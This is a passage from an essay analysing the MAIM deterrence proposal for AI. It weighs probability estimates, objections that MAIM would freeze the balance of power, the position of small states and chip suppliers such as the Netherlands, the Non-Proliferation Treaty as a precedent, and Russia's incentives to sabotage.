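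MAIM's advocates can accept nearly all of this, since they have only ever claimed that it would delay development by some years. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay anticipated part of it, and suggested that states which valued the standoff might deliberately keep their computing centralised, or threaten any rival that began building a large underground datacenter. That could keep large projects within reach of sabotage for longer, but it would not affect small ones. If MAIM only slows development, the rivals have to achieve détente, agree on inspections and solve alignment while sabotage still works, and delay alone will not accomplish any of this. If they are still threatening each other when sabotage stops working, *Against racing to AGI* describes escalation as quite plausible.

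Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 percent that the MAIM dynamic slows AI by six months or more. He gets this by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect that an American superintelligence would disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China carries out sabotage that sets American AI back by at least six months. If both happen, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. These inputs are one analyst's guesses, and he says the delay could be much longer if it happened. He also recommends research on alignment and verification whatever one thinks of MAIM. Progress on alignment would shorten the delay the world needs, which helps if nobody can make a long one last.

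### Would it freeze the balance of power?

Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM would lock in the present balance of power. They think the United States may not want to give up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic, as MAIM would require. They outline an alternative in which the United States threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its AI projects and hides their progress. They admit this is risky, but it keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory, and they don't find it obviously riskier than a MAIM regime without strong coordination on red lines.

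China might dislike a freeze as much as the United States would. MIRI points out that China openly intends to match or overtake the United States in every field, and concludes that neither country is satisfied enough with its position for the standoff to be stable.

States could still compete in everything below the red line, so "freeze" is too strong a word. If one economy grew at 5 percent a year and another at 3, the faster one would grow 47 percent larger relative to the slower one in 20 years, and MAIM would not prevent this. MAIM rules out only the kind of victory that leaves every other state helpless. The more realistic danger may be that a country losing the ordinary competition starts to call its rival's ordinary progress a bid for dominance.

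How much an American government should mind giving up that victory depends on how it values each outcome and how likely it thinks each one is. To use Delaney's way of comparing outcomes, suppose it values a future that the United States dominates at 100, one that it shares with China at 70, and a failure to solve alignment at zero. If researchers have a 40 percent chance of solving alignment in a race and a 60 percent chance with the extra time MAIM allows, racing is worth 40 and MAIM is worth 42. If MAIM also carried a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that left nothing of value, and racing carried none, MAIM would drop to 37.8 and racing would be the better choice. But it is hard to see why racing would carry no such risk, since fear of a racing rival is the reason for sabotage. If both paths carry the same risk of war, MAIM stays slightly ahead.

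The objection is stronger against the intended ending than against the standoff itself, because a balance that lasts for some years can change afterwards. If the great powers build a superintelligence together and negotiate how to divide the benefits, each will bargain with the power it has at the time, and the agreement could last as long as the superintelligence does.

### States that can neither build nor sabotage

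Most governments would take no part in that negotiation, because they can't build a frontier model and couldn't do much damage to somebody else's. They still benefit if MAIM works, because no single country gets the power to dominate them, and a reckless project that could have killed their citizens is stopped before it is finished. Their only obligation under any treaty or inspection would be to help keep chips away from smugglers.

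Small countries have no say in how deterrence works, and they cannot threaten anyone to change it. The great powers decide where the red line lies and how much risk of war they will run to defend it. A small country would probably prefer a much earlier line, because it gains little from another year of American or Chinese progress but would share fully in the harm from a loss of control.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious precedent, and it is discouraging. It promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons, and it committed the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The treaty was initially set to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers still have their weapons. India, which objected from the start to dividing the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states, never signed,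 and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. An unequal arrangement that its designers call temporary can last a long time, and the states most likely to reject it are those nearly strong enough to join the privileged group.

Some countries could slow a frontier AI project without attacking it, by refusing to sell it what it needs. The Netherlands has no top-rank AI developer, but the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan hold other parts of the supply chain. In return for continuing to sell, these countries could ask for a share of the benefits or an earlier red line. It is unclear whether they would dare to refuse the United States, on which most of them rely for their defence.

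*The Closing Window* expects an agreement on restraint to rest on the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. Such an agreement gets harder to reach if AI development spreads to more countries, because there are more governments to satisfy, or if fewer states clearly align with either power. Both changes would give smaller countries more influence and make a standoff between two superpowers less adequate.

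Russia is a special case because it has a weak AI programme and a strong capacity for sabotage. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, because it can't hope to compete in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. The scenario in which the United States and China advance at equal speed looks calm only if Russia is left out, because Russia would see both rivals pulling ahead of it.

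The same goes for the shared superintelligence at the end. If it could overcome a nuclear deterrent, it could overcome those of Russia, France, Britain and India, and these countries would face a joint American and Chinese monopoly instead of an American one. By MAIM's reasoning, they would have grounds to sabotage it. The great powers could prevent that by admitting every nuclear state to the project, but then more governments would have to agree on each step, and more could break away with a copy.
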